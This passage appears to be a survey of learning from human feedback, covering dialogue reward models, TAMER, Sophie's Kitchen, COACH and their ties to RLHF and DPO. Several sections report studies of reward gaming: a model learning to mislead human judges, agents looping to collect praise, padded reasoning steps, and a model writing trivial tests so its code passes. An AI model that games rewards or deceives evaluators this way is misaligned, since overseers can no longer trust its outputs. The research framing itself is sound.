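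Training on simulated callers used no ratings from real callers, so the resulting policy could not have learned to please people at the expense of the task. Its general competence was enough to make its failures harder to see. Some of those failures were probably also milder. By this standard, a system that finds the right pub but omits the postcode fails, as does one that never finds a pub, though a caller might reasonably forgive the missing postcode.

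Callers were partly to blame for unreliable ratings. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) explain in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that paid callers forgot parts of the task, such as asking for the phone number, and then reported success because they had everything they remembered wanting. Some worried that a bad rating would affect their payment, and others did not take much care. Unpaid callers from the public may be too polite to complain, and many hang up as soon as they have what they need.

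In simulations by Gašić and colleagues, incorrect rewards harmed learning more than errors in the system's input did. The success rate fell relatively little when they corrupted up to half of the input, but much further when they made the reward wrong 30% of the time. They also compared ratings with task sheets for 1,952 of the recorded calls and found that the two agreed in 1,362. A policy trained on only those 1,362 calls did better in simulation than one trained on all 1,952.

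The group used this filter in its later experiments, discarding every call in which the caller's rating and the objective check disagreed. As a result, one experiment needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones, and another needed about 850. The filter also required a task sheet, so it would not work for a system that served the public.

### Asking only when the prediction is uncertain

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) replaced the filter with a reward model trained alongside the policy.

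1. A neural network compressed the whole call into a list of 64 numbers. It had learned to do so from 8,565 earlier calls, without needing to know which had succeeded.
2. A Gaussian process compared this list with those of calls that callers had already rated, and estimated the probability that the new call was a success.
3. If the probability lay between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer served as the verdict and became a new example for the reward model. Outside that range the system relied on the prediction and did not ask.
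4. The policy received 20 for a success or 0 for a failure, minus the number of turns, and learned from the result.

The range started at 0 to 1, so the system initially asked for feedback after every call. The range narrowed over the first 50 calls. As the reward model was trained on more examples, its predictions were uncertain for fewer calls.

The Gaussian process measures how closely the outcomes of two calls, d and d′, should agree:

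k(d, d′) = p² × exp(−|d − d′|² / 2l²) + σ²

The first part is large for similar calls and shrinks as they become less alike, at a rate set by l. The last part, σ², allows for noise in the ratings, so the model doesn't have to treat every rating as correct, and one careless key press among many consistent ratings has little effect on its predictions for similar calls. The model estimated the amount of noise from the data.

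Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, for 850 calls each. The system asked for feedback about 150 times per policy. They compared it with a system that asked after every call, as older methods had, and treated each answer as correct. Between calls 400 and 500, the two performed about equally, with success rates of 91.7% for the system with the reward model and 90.7% for the other. Between calls 500 and 850, the rates were 90.9% and 87.1%, a statistically significant difference.

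These percentages are callers' own ratings, which the group already knew to be unreliable. Callers were more often satisfied, but the ratings don't show whether more of them got the right phone number. The policy trained only on filtered calls, where the caller's rating and the objective check agreed, came last at 85.0%, and the comparison tested it on the rating alone.

The reward model was also biased towards predicting success, because successes greatly outnumbered failures in its training data. Across the three runs, its predictions were used instead of callers' ratings for 2,096 calls. Callers rated 204 of these as failures, but the model classified only 52% of those correctly, so the policy received the 20-point reward for success on nearly a hundred failed calls.

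The noise term also could not correct the error that Gašić and colleagues had found in 2011. It allows for random rating errors, which average out over many calls. But callers who mistake a competent system's failures for successes err in the same direction every time, so a model of their ratings learns to count those failures as successes.

The group also knew the argument for using comparisons instead of absolute scores. Su and colleagues cite *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012) as an attempt to use comparisons in dialogue. They say the study asked users to rank pairs of dialogues, which they thought too costly for real applications. In fact, Sugiyama and colleagues had people rate dialogues, then calculated pairwise preferences from the ratings. They estimated a reward function from those preferences instead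 of writing one by hand. Learning a reward from pairwise preferences is also the core of RLHF, and Christiano and colleagues, who made it work for simulated robots in 2017, list the paper among their predecessors.

### Judged and actual success since RLHF

In RLHF, as in the dialogue systems, people can judge an output successful when it isn't, but these errors are harder to detect. The Cambridge callers could in principle have checked their task sheets, whereas someone comparing two long answers about law or medicine may have no way to find out which is right. The reward model is then trained on that person's judgment, even if an answer misled them.

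In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge, within a few minutes, whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs. Callers in Cambridge had also missed more failures, but as the dialogue system got better at its job. Since this model had not improved, the rise in missed errors points to the training on human approval itself.

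Developers have partly returned to NJFun's solution. For mathematics and programming, they now often give the reward when a program confirms the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. This approach shares NJFun's limitation, because someone must decide the right answer or write the tests beforehand. A request for advice on a difficult letter has neither, so developers still depend on judgements from people or other models for such requests.

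Su and colleagues' other idea, using a reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty to decide when to ask for feedback, did not become part of standard RLHF. Christiano and colleagues had requested comparisons where several reward models disagreed, but the three-step recipe uses a single model that outputs one score. That score doesn't show whether an answer is unlike anything the raters saw, which would make it less reliable.

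Researchers have recently revived both parts of the idea. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to give each answer a range of possible scores, and penalises the policy for answers whose scores are uncertain. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the comparisons from which a language model would learn most, so that raters spend less time on easy ones. Such methods reduce the number of labels needed and discourage the policy from producing answers unlike those raters have judged. They offer less protection against the errors Wen and colleagues describe, because a reward model can assign a high score with little uncertainty to an answer that fools nearly everyone.

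## TAMER, an agent that learned to predict its trainer's approval (2008–2018)

A few years before the Cambridge telephone system, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Throughout a task, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behavior and another for bad, whereas the Cambridge system asked callers for one rating at the end of each call. TAMER learns to predict the key presses and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

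Knox and Stone (2008) designed *TAMER* to let people who could not program teach a machine quickly. A trainer can praise or scold an agent without being able to do the task, as demonstration requires, or knowing what went wrong, as advice requires. Cobot had already learned from such feedback, but it used the feedback directly as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. TAMER instead fits a model of the trainer's feedback, so the agent can keep working after the trainer has left.

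### Predicting the next key press

Suppose a trainer has some consistent way of judging actions, H(s, a), which gives the approval for taking action a in state s. TAMER learns an estimate of H. In the first version the estimate was a weighted sum of features:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Knox and Stone first tried this on Tetris, a game in which the player tries to complete rows in a grid by placing falling shapes made of four blocks. Completed rows disappear. They used 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Each f measured how much a placement would change one of these features. The agent then repeated four steps.

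1. It calculated Ĥ for every possible placement of the falling shape.
2. It chose the placement with the highest value.
3. If the trainer pressed a key, it calculated the error, h − Ĥ, where h was the trainer's feedback.
4. It changed each weight by α × error × f, where α is a small step size.

For example, suppose the weight on holes is −0.1 and a placement creates two holes but changes nothing else. The predicted approval is −0.2. If the trainer presses "bad", worth −1, the error is −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.8) × 2 = −0.16, from −0.1 to −0.26. The agent now predicts −0.52 for the same mistake and will prefer any placement with higher predicted approval.

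This is supervised learning, like predicting house prices from floor area. Reinforcement learning agents usually need to make some random moves to discover better actions. TAMER mostly doesn't, because if the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted approval eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead. But trainers can't steer the agent towards good actions they don't know about.

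The agent skips steps 3 and 4 when the trainer is silent. If silence counted as zero, a satisfied trainer who stopped pressing keys would gradually cancel the praise that had produced the good behaviour.

Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose learning methods that could follow a changing H. The paper that introduced COACH, a later method, argued that this was not enough, because people judge an action by comparing it with the agent's current behavior.

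### Which action the trainer meant

A Tetris agent placed less than one shape per second, which left the trainer time to judge each placement. In Mountain Car, another standard test, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer has pressed a key, it has already taken another action.

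Knox and Stone therefore spread each key press over several recent actions. They assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds, and for Mountain Car they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. The credit for an action is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. If each action lasts 0.15 seconds and the key press comes just as one ends, that action gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The action before it takes up 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second range of possible delays, so it gets 25%. The two before that get 37.5% each. The agent averages the features of these actions, weighted by their credit, then predicts the approval for that average and learns from the error.

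TAMER corrects only for the delay caused by the trainer's reaction time. In most reinforcement learning, a reward may come long after the decision that earned it, and the algorithm has to work out which of hundreds of earlier actions deserve credit. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already worked this out. A chess teacher can scold a pupil for a careless move without waiting for the pupil to lose. If the trainer already considers later consequences when pressing a key, the agent doesn't need to add up future approval, so it can use a discount factor of 0 and choose the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback.

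The argument assumes that the trainer can see what the agent is doing and foresee where it will lead. Knox and Stone acknowledged that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the trainer could not always see the agent's behaviour or where results came late.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had no technical background. Knox and Stone reported each person's third attempt, after two practice runs, and compared the agents with published programs that had learned without a trainer.

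| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned to play passably within three games, when most of the other programs had learned nothing, but the best of those programs eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. They may have been right about this version. Some of the stronger programs used the same features, so Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER was limited by either its small, fixed-size updates or the difficulty of expressing a person's approval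 as a weighted sum of those features.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, with one practice run and two that counted. The study compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts at the hill and the other over twenty. On average, the TAMER agents reached the top sooner than the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the twenty-attempt version for about five attempts, after which it caught up. With the five worst trainers, TAMER did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

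Both experiments counted the agent's attempts but not the trainer's time. That makes sense for a robot that can break, but it makes less sense for a computer game that can run all night unattended.

### A robot and a bowling game

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes the first use of TAMER on a physical robot, Nexi, at the MIT Media Lab. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and a camera system gave it the location of an object on the floor. Knox taught it five behaviours using a remote control with one button for praise and another for punishment. These included stopping at conversational distance from the object, turning away from it, and throwing a "tantrum" when someone took it away. Going to the object took 27 minutes of active training. The other four took between 5 and 10 minutes each, after more practice and a change of teaching strategy.

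In most of the failed sessions, Knox punished or praised responses to a scene that Nexi was not detecting. When the object moved out of the cameras' range, the robot kept acting on the object's last known position. An audible alarm solved this. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* shows that one algorithm could learn several behaviours from feedback alone, but the only trainer was one of TAMER's inventors, so it offers little evidence of how well an ordinary owner would do.

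In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network so that an agent could learn from raw images. They chose the Atari game Bowling, in which leading reinforcement learning systems scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. Two successive game screens contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from a trainer's few key presses, so the team first trained a network, without any feedback, to compress the screens to 100 numbers. A trainer gave about 1,000 pieces of feedback in a session. The agent stored them all and learned from each repeatedly.

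Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. Six of the agents beat their trainer's own score, and the other three equalled it. On average, the nine agents also outscored a professional games tester. The original TAMER, which used a weighted sum, learned nothing useful in the same time. Deep TAMER shows that people can teach a skill beyond their own level if they can recognise a good result, though Warnell and colleagues tested only one game.

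They also had to widen the credit-assignment window to about four seconds, because trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell before pressing a key. A narrower window gave worse results. TAMER ignored the future on the assumption that trainers foresee an action's consequences. These trainers waited to see them instead, which worked because the consequences in bowling arrive within seconds.

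### How praise can keep an agent from finishing

Systems that learned from human reward had used unusually low discount factors for years, apparently without anyone remarking on it. Cobot's was 0.7, whereas 0.9 or more is normal when a programmer writes the reward. In 2012, Knox and Stone identified the pattern in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and attributed it to people giving more praise than punishment. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 had given more praise and one had given equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines per game gave more praise than punishment.

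An agent that considers only the trainer's next key press can learn from someone who praises most actions, as long as the best action gets the most praise. But an agent that adds up future praise may learn not to finish the task, because the praise would then stop. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem.

Imagine a robot that has to leave a room. It can walk in a loop of four steps, for which the trainer gives +1, +1, −0.5 and −0.5, and then it is back at the door. Going through the door earns +5 and ends the task. With a discount factor γ, looping forever is worth

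(1 + γ − 0.5γ² − 0.5γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

The numerator is the value of one lap, and the denominator accounts for all later laps. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 1.13 / 0.34, or about 3.3, so the robot leaves. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 1.01 / 0.039, or about 26, so the robot circles forever. The robot switches from leaving to circling at about γ = 0.94. At γ = 1 the loop has infinite value, so no finite reward for leaving can exceed it.

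The trainer in this example gave reasonable feedback, praising the two good steps, criticizing the two bad ones, and giving by far the most praise for leaving. To prevent the loop at every discount factor, the trainer would have to ensure that no possible loop had a positive total.

To test the idea, Knox and Stone took the feedback models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents to maximise total predicted approval, with various discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, the car never reached the top within the time limit with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. The failing agents collected more predicted approval than the successful ones. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five went round in circles.

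These trainers had taught agents that used a discount factor of 0, and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted agent. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. The task was to guide a simulated robot through a maze of 30 squares. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). Trainers did adapt, and most of those whose agents used a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with positive total feedback.

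A trainer could avoid such loops by only punishing the agent, which would make it hurry to finish the task. But if the task can also end in failure, such as a car crash, the agent may hurry towards the nearest failure instead.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found a better remedy. They sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let it count the praise it would earn on the next round. Reaching the goal then no longer ended the praise, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned the maze as well as agents that gave little or no weight to future praise.

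The far-sighted agents also adapted better when the maze changed. After training, Knox and Stone blocked the best route and tested the agents that had mastered the maze. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, while none with a discount factor below 0.9 did. An agent that considers only the next key press learns one route, so its trainer has to teach it again when that route is blocked.

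However, the remedy worked reliably only because the maze was small enough for the agent to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit in the maze, performance fell sharply. Most feedback was positive and unexplored squares started at zero, so familiar squares looked better than unknown ones, and the agent stayed near them. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning to further research.

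### One reply at a time

RLHF also learns a model of approval, but the standard recipe scores a whole reply as one choice. This rules out positive circuits, because the model can't accumulate reward sentence by sentence and the effective discount factor between replies is 0. Training therefore gives a chatbot no incentive to prolong a conversation to earn future approval, but also none to plan for later turns.

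In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that developers of systems such as ChatGPT assume they have learned a reward for a task with many turns, but then use it as if the task had only one. They propose that people who compare two pieces of behaviour are instead judging how good the decisions were, not how much reward each piece collected. For example, if every step in a maze loses one point, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both lose two points, but most people would prefer the steps towards the goal.

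If people judge this way, a model of their preferences learns the optimal advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop of actions can have a positive total, and the discount factor doesn't change which behaviour is best. It is therefore correct, and simpler, for the agent to consider only the next score, as TAMER's inventors had argued for feedback given by key presses.

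But a learned model is only approximate. Knox and colleagues found that if its errors raise the best action's score above 0 in some situations, an agent that adds up the scores can again go wrong. How badly depends on the loops available to it. They tested this with preferences simulated from their own theory of how people judge. For chatbots, the theory also requires raters to consider how the conversation will continue. A rater who sees a single reply has to imagine the user's next message, and may not try.

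Longer horizons have since returned, mainly in training models to reason through problems and carry out tasks in several steps. Some developers use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when training added up these scores, the model learned to produce more "thinking" steps, which scored highly, and to avoid solution steps that might be wrong. This resembles a positive circuit, in which an agent repeats a loop of states to keep collecting reward. A text never returns to an earlier state, but the model likewise gets more reward by continuing than by finishing. In another setting, which penalised answers with many steps, the model learned to put everything into one very long step. The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that padding can't raise the overall score.

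Scoring each step also requires a reliable scorer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the trained model may sound more correct while becoming less reliable. The common alternative is to check only the final answer and credit every word equally, including those in mistaken steps. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model instead picks out where a failed solution went wrong, returns to that point and tries several continuations. Comparing their outcomes shows which decisions mattered there. This consistently outperformed the usual method. TAMER could rely on the trainer to locate a mistake by pressing the key within a second of it.

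*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design close to TAMER's, but its aim was to stop models from learning plans that earn a high reward in ways their overseers would not notice. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the reward the code earned. The model learned to write tests that were valid but trivial to pass, and its score rose while the quality of its code, measured by better tests, was low. MONA trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Models trained this way scored lower on their own tests but wrote much better programs.

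As with TAMER, the person or model giving approval has to supply the foresight, so the method may miss good strategies that this overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited. The method also does not stop a single reply from flattering the user, since flattery earns approval immediately.

### TAMER as an ancestor of RLHF

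TAMER and RLHF share the central idea of training a model to predict human approval and then using that model in place of the person. PARADISE had done this for telephone calls a decade before TAMER. The documented link between TAMER and RLHF is weak, although people often describe TAMER as an ancestor of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER in their 2017 paper as related work, not as the source of their method.

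TAMER and RLHF also differ at almost every step. A TAMER trainer watches one agent live and grades what it has just done, while RLHF raters compare finished outputs, usually without contact with the model in training. TAMER's feedback is already numerical, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model to turn comparisons into scores. By 2017 the two approaches were competing. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that Christiano's method needed a simulator and about 10 million training steps, whereas Deep TAMER learned Bowling in a few thousand.

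That speed depended on having few actions to choose from. Deep TAMER could predict the approval for each of Bowling's four possible actions and choose the action with the highest prediction, so it needed no separate policy. A language model has too many possible replies to score them all, so RLHF trains a separate policy to produce high-scoring ones.

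## Sophie's Kitchen and the virtual dog, two studies of how people give reward (2006–2017)

TAMER treats each key press as a consistent judgment of something the agent has just done. Two experiments tested assumptions like these. In 2006, volunteers taught a simulated robot to bake a cake, and most tried to reward things it had not done yet. In 2017, online workers trained a virtual dog, and whether they praised or scolded a step depended on the dog's earlier behavior.

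### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people play a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie, the robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. To bake a cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. If Sophie makes certain mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, it loses a point and the attempt ends.

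Players could not give orders. They dragged the mouse up or down to send Sophie a number between −1 and 1, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, treated as ordinary reward. Players could also click on an object to show what a message was about. The researchers added this option only to find out what people were trying to communicate, and the algorithm ignored the clicks. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after training. All but one taught Sophie the task.

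The instructions described the messages as feedback, and players who used them that way would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the clicks were on that object. The clearest evidence came from the 15 players who rewarded an empty bowl or tray. Sophie had done nothing useful with a bowl that was still empty on the shelf, so rewarding it makes sense only as a hint to pick it up.

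Q-learning cannot use such a hint. If Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf, a reward intended to mean "now take the bowl" made Sophie more likely to put the eggs back again.

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, and Knox and Stone later found the same bias among TAMER's trainers. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the bias was not a response to good behaviour. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on scolding because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. When a later version of the game had a separate button for encouragement, players used the reward channel less to encourage Sophie.

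Players also gave more feedback over the first three quarters of a session, until many were sending about one reward per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, as it had with Cobot. In interviews, players said they had at first seen no effect, then noticed Sophie improving in sudden jumps and concluded that their rewards were working. Many also stopped clicking on objects after correctly working out that it made no difference. The two results are compatible because these sessions were short, while Cobot's users had months. Feedback may rise while people are discovering that it works and fall once they are satisfied or bored.

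### A guidance channel and a hesitant glance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave players a separate way to send the hints they had been improvising. A right click drew a yellow square around an object, while the left button still sent rewards. Sophie now paused for 1.5 seconds before each action, and if the player had marked an object, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving it.

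Thomaz first tried this herself, training ten agents with guidance and ten without. Guidance reduced the average number of attempts from 6.4 to 4.5, and of actions from 151.5 to 92.6. Ordinary players benefited more. Those who could give guidance needed 48.8% fewer attempts and 54.9% fewer actions than those who could only give rewards, and had 37.5% fewer failed attempts. These figures count Sophie's steps, not the players' time. The saving in time was probably smaller, because there was a pause before every action and the player had more to do.

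Players still could not tell when Sophie needed help, so the researchers made its uncertainty visible. If several actions seemed about equally good, Sophie looked at each of the objects involved for a second before choosing, but it acted at once when it had a clear favourite. Among people who played on the web, the share of guidance that arrived when Sophie had three or more options rose from 36% without the glances to 48% with them. The share that arrived when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (Both groups include moments with exactly three.) The differences were modest but statistically significant. People timed their help better when they could see the glances, which should speed up learning, though the comparison did not measure learning speed.

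### The same step, praised and scolded

TAMER has a problem if people judge every action against what the learner usually does, because the feedback it has to predict then changes whenever the learner's behavior changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people judge actions this way.

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

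Each dog made three walks, following a script whatever the worker did. On the first two, a bad dog went straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. On the third walk every dog took the detour, so all the workers saw the same first step.

| Behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third walk | Median |
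|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and scold it otherwise. The result for the bad dog differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper does not report how many people took part. The alright dog may also have received the harshest score for another reason. The script had it ignore two walks' worth of feedback, which may have annoyed some of its trainers.

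### COACH treats feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a trainer's feedback resembles the advantage, which reinforcement learning defines as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward, so it is the average of the Q values in s, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action.

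Suppose a learner has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. If it almost always picks the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action's advantage is about 5 − 0 = +5. Once it almost always picks the best, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about 5 − 10 = −5.

| What the learner usually does | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
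| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| The best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers work similarly. They reward a half-right action while it is an improvement and stop accepting it later, as in the "middle" column. They also react more strongly to big improvements, and praise a good habit less once the animal has acquired it, as in the last column. This last pattern offers another reason, besides boredom and contentment, why feedback to Cobot fell, since people who reward progress would stop when there was no more to make.

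Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's feedback wherever an ordinary algorithm would use an advantage that it had estimated itself:

change in policy = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is a small step size, f is the feedback, and the last term is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make action a more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence counts as zero and changes nothing. Unlike TAMER, COACH adjusts the policy without first learning to predict the feedback.

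If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better. The same holds if the trainer shifts the feedback by the same amount for every action in a given situation, since the shift cancels out over many trials. This tolerance is useful because the dog's trainers did not give exact advantages. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, but workers gave it −18.3. A general tilt towards praise, like that of Sophie's players, is also harmless if it favours all actions equally.

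### Which method suits which trainer

To compare algorithms, MacGlashan and colleagues simulated three kinds of trainer in a grid similar to the dog's, and ran each combination 99 times.

| Simulated trainer | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards the goal and punishes forbidden squares, nothing else | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly until feedback could reach earlier steps |
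| Also praises every correct step | Failed, because it kept collecting praise instead of finishing | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| Gives the advantage over current behaviour | Mostly floundered | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the trainer it was designed for. COACH did well with two of the three trainers, and it also learned reasonable behaviour with the first once a reward could count towards earlier actions. Which algorithm to use depends on how people give feedback in practice, and the virtual dog study is evidence for the third row.

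The team then used a games controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, so the software needed a rule for how far back each reward should count. An ordinary reward of +1 faded quickly, so an action from one second earlier got about a fifth of the credit. A special reward of +4 barely faded, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence with one press.

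With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to go to the ball and turn away, then separately taught it to do the same with a cylinder. The robot combined the two behaviours by going back and forth between the objects. For the fifth, the trainer used a technique from animal training, luring the robot to the cylinder with the ball and then giving +4 feedback. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder with no ball present.

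TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the other two, partly because it forgot earlier lessons while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example to show why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards with a large total, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

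Suppose TAMER predicts an approval of 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward. The trainer then praises the robot with a reward of 1 for staying. Because this is less than 4, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, and if that prediction falls below 3, the robot drives off. This can't happen with COACH, because any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

The robot trials are weaker evidence than the simulation because the only trainer, who co-wrote the paper, deliberately rewarded progress and gradually reduced praise, the kind of feedback COACH is designed for. TAMER's inventor had earlier trained a robot successfully using a feedback style that suited TAMER.

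### What changes when people compare

The virtual dog's trainers can't look inside the learner, and can judge an action against its usual behaviour only after watching it for a while. An RLHF rater who compares two texts doesn't see a learner, so a learner's progress can't sway the rater's judgement.

The arithmetic supports this reply. For two actions a and b in the same situation,

A(s, a) − A(s, b) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) − (Q(s, b) − V(s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

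V, the part that depends most directly on the learner's habits, cancels out when two options are compared. In the example above, the middle action beats the worst by 5 in every row of the table. A rater who unconsciously judged two texts against the learner's current level would still choose the same one, because that level is the same for both.

The argument does not extend to ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs-up from a daily user who remembers how the chatbot behaved last month. Standard RLHF still uses an advantage, but the software calculates it. In the third step, the algorithm usually compares a reply's score with the average score expected from the current policy, so a reply that earned credit early in training may lose it later, even though the raters' choices have not changed.

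In the theory of preferences that Knox and colleagues propose, the yardstick is the best possible behaviour, not what the learner does now. They call the shortfall regret, which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. For a stretch of behaviour,

regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

where V* is the total reward that perfect play would earn from a given point. In their maze, where each step loses one point, two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and two steps away from it have a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for walking back. In the three-action example, the regrets are 10, 5 and 0 whatever the learner usually does. The middle action never earns credit, so regret does not describe the dog's trainers. As a theory of comparisons it has better support. In a 2022 paper, Knox's group found that regret fitted people's actual choices better than the total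 reward in each stretch did, and that models based on it needed fewer comparisons.

For a chatbot trained one reply at a time, it makes little difference whether people judge by regret or by total reward, because the two theories predict the same choices when both options start from the same situation and finish the task. The predictions can differ when people compare parts of a longer conversation or task.

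An agent that has learned the optimal advantage can simply take the highest-scoring action, but a language model has too many possible replies for that. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), a group that included Knox, found a way round this in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. For an optimal policy that also has to keep some randomness, the advantage of an action equals the logarithm of its probability times a constant, c. The policy can therefore take the place of the reward model:

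P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (L₁ − L₂)))

L₁ and L₂ are the sums of the log probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in each option. Training adjusts the policy until the formula fits people's recorded choices. When the options are single replies to the same prompt and an added term limits drift from the starting model, this method becomes direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common way to fit a language model to comparisons without a reward model. DPO was originally derived from the usual reward-based theory. The regret model justifies the same procedure in another way and extends it to tasks with several steps.

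### Fresh and old comparisons

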